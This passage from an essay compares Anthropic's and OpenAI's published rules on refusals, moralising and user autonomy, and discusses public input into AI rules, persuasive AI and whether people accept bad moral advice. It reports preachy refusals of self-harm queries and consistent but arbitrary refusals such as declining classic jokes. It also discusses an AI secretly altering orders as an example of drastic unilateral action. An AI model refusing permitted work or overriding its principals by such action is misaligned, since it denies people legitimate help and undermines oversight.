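Control also had the clearest effect in the experiment with the snacks. After the explanation, Lee and colleagues let each group discuss the division and change it. Only 22 per cent of the groups changed anything, but all the groups thought the division fair once they could change it. Seventeen participants said they had looked for a better arrangement and concluded that there might not be one. The discussion itself may explain much of the effect, since participants could hear why someone wanted an item, such as to eat it on a flight. Every group went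 through the stages in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of control from that of discussion.

The algorithm's numbers sometimes discouraged generosity. In one group, a participant who had received a single item wanted to give it to someone who valued it more, and that person was happy to have it. Then a third member pointed out how much this would lower the giver's score. The intended recipient became uncomfortable, and the group left the division as it was, although it was free to overrule the algorithm.

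People can adjust some moral guidance by degrees, but not all of it. An app that recommends giving 10 per cent of one's income to charity could let users change the figure by a percentage point. A car that refuses to go to the races leaves its passenger no similar way to adjust the decision. The nearest equivalent might be a car that makes the trip once its passenger has read the objections, but that car would be giving advice rather than refusing.

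Acceptance also achieves different things in forecasting and in moral guidance. Dietvorst and colleagues knew that their model predicted better than most participants did, so persuading people to use it improved their predictions and earned them more money. Letting people adjust the forecasts by two percentiles would presumably have made them more willing to use a worse model too.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

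Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since first publishing it in 2024. The table compares the January constitution with the 2025 versions of the Model Spec.

| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec | Sense of arbitrariness it bears on |
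|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | Claude may decline a task, but should be open about not helping instead of secretly doing it badly | The assistant should acknowledge that it can't fulfil the request | Unexplained |
| Explaining a refusal | Claude may keep its reasons to itself, but should tell users what it can't help with so that they can look elsewhere | Refusals should be brief, without accusing the user or citing particular rules | Unexplained and badly justified |
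| Moralising | Claude should not lecture people who have not asked for ethical guidance | The assistant should not be preachy or condescending, or steer users towards an agenda of its own | Chosen without standing |
| Users' choices | If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards respecting the user's choice | The assistant should respect people's right to make their own decisions | Chosen without standing |
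| Like cases | Claude should imagine everyone who might send the same message and choose a response that suits them as a group | The assistant should rank instructions from OpenAI, developers and users in the same order each time | Inconsistent |

Both companies want their models to avoid the kind of rebuke that made people like a robot less when the offence was small. Neither requires a model to explain every refusal, even though users find explained refusals somewhat easier to accept. The companies have some grounds for this, since someone with bad intentions can use a detailed explanation to get round the refusal.

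Anthropic advises Claude to imagine everyone who might send a given message. This helps Claude treat like cases alike, because it usually can't tell one sender from another. But it also means Claude may refuse someone with a good purpose because of what others might do. A humorist asking for classic jokes might call that refusal arbitrary, even though it is consistent.

The constitution also says that if Claude objects to a task on moral grounds, it should raise its concerns or decline to take part, and not take drastic action on its own. Anthropic adds that Claude should not use refusals as leverage to steer what happens next. Under these rules, Claude could decline to plan a military supply flight, but could not alter the orders to keep the aircraft on the ground.

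The models do not always meet these aims. Li and colleagues found refusals that condemned requests about suicide and self-harm, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of not sounding preachy.

### Who may write the rules

Publishing the rules helps with three of the four ways a stance can seem arbitrary. Users can look up the reason for a refusal, judge whether it is a good one, and check whether the model applies it consistently. Publication does not give a company the right to make the rules, and it may even draw attention to whether the company has that right. The Pentagon, for example, complained about the values in Claude's constitution, which anyone could read.

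Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to act in ways that people with very different views could reasonably accept. If Claude succeeds, fewer people will have cause to object to how it acts, but some could still object that a company chose the rule.

Both companies have also asked the public for its views. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic had written. The researchers then trained one model on each set. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias, and people found the two about equally helpful and harmless.

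*Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge possible answers from its models. Their views mostly matched the company's Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not.

Neither project measured whether people accept a refusal more readily because the public helped write the rule. The equal ratings for Anthropic's two models are not evidence against this, because people were rating the models' answers, not who chose the principles. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same refusal and attributing the rule to the company, a panel of citizens, or a legislature. In a fourth version, participants would first vote on the rule themselves.

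The last version matters because taking part may feel very different from hearing that someone else did. Everyone in the snack experiment could speak before the group decided on the division. But a panel of 1,000 leaves out nearly all of a popular chatbot's users, who may care little whether the strangers writing the rules sit on a panel or work at the company. A panel could still be worth having if it produced better rules.

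Lee and colleagues also mention evidence that people think a decision is fairer if they can express an opinion about it, even after it is final. A company could exploit this by adding a comment box that nobody reads. Users who filled it in might well feel better about the rules without having influenced them.

### Acceptance of bad advice

An explanation with no content, the ability to adjust the output by two percentiles, and a comment box that nobody reads could each increase acceptance without improving the guidance. Skilful argument can do the same. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money, although being better at fundraising doesn't make the charity more deserving.

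The chatbot in the donation experiment by Maier and colleagues had no such effect, but it mostly went along with what people already wanted. Developers can apparently choose whether a model caters to its users' inclinations or changes them, and users can readily accept its advice in either case.

Persuasive AI can also do good. Landes and colleagues cite work by Costello and others in which short conversations with ChatGPT reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not changed significantly two months later. Researchers could check the chatbot's claims in those conversations against the facts. Moral advice is harder to check, and people's acceptance of it doesn't show that it is good. In the footbridge experiments, most people agreed with ChatGPT whichever side it took, so at least one group had accepted bad advice.

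A better measure than total acceptance is whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice. Researchers could test this with questions on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether to return a lost wallet, by having a chatbot sometimes recommend the wrong answer. Suppose, with invented figures, that they compare two designs:

| | People accept good advice | People accept bad advice |
|---|---|---|
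| Smooth design | 80% | 70% |
| Questioning design | 60% | 20% |

The smooth design is persuasive and rarely invites doubt. The questioning design states the best objection to its own recommendation. If *p* is the share of the advice that is good, then people respond wrongly, by rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice, in these proportions:

smooth design: 0.2*p* + 0.7(1 − *p*)

questioning design: 0.4*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)

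The two designs do equally well when *p* is 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If a larger share of the advice is good, people do better with the smooth design, because they benefit from following nearly everything. If a smaller share is good, they do better with the questioning one. The calculation gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but they often aren't equally serious. Rejecting good advice usually leaves people with their own judgement, while accepting bad advice could lead them to do something they would never otherwise have considered.

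Nobody knows the value of *p* for moral advice from current chatbots, and it probably varies by the kind of question. A company that measured only how often users followed the advice would choose the smooth design regardless of *p*.
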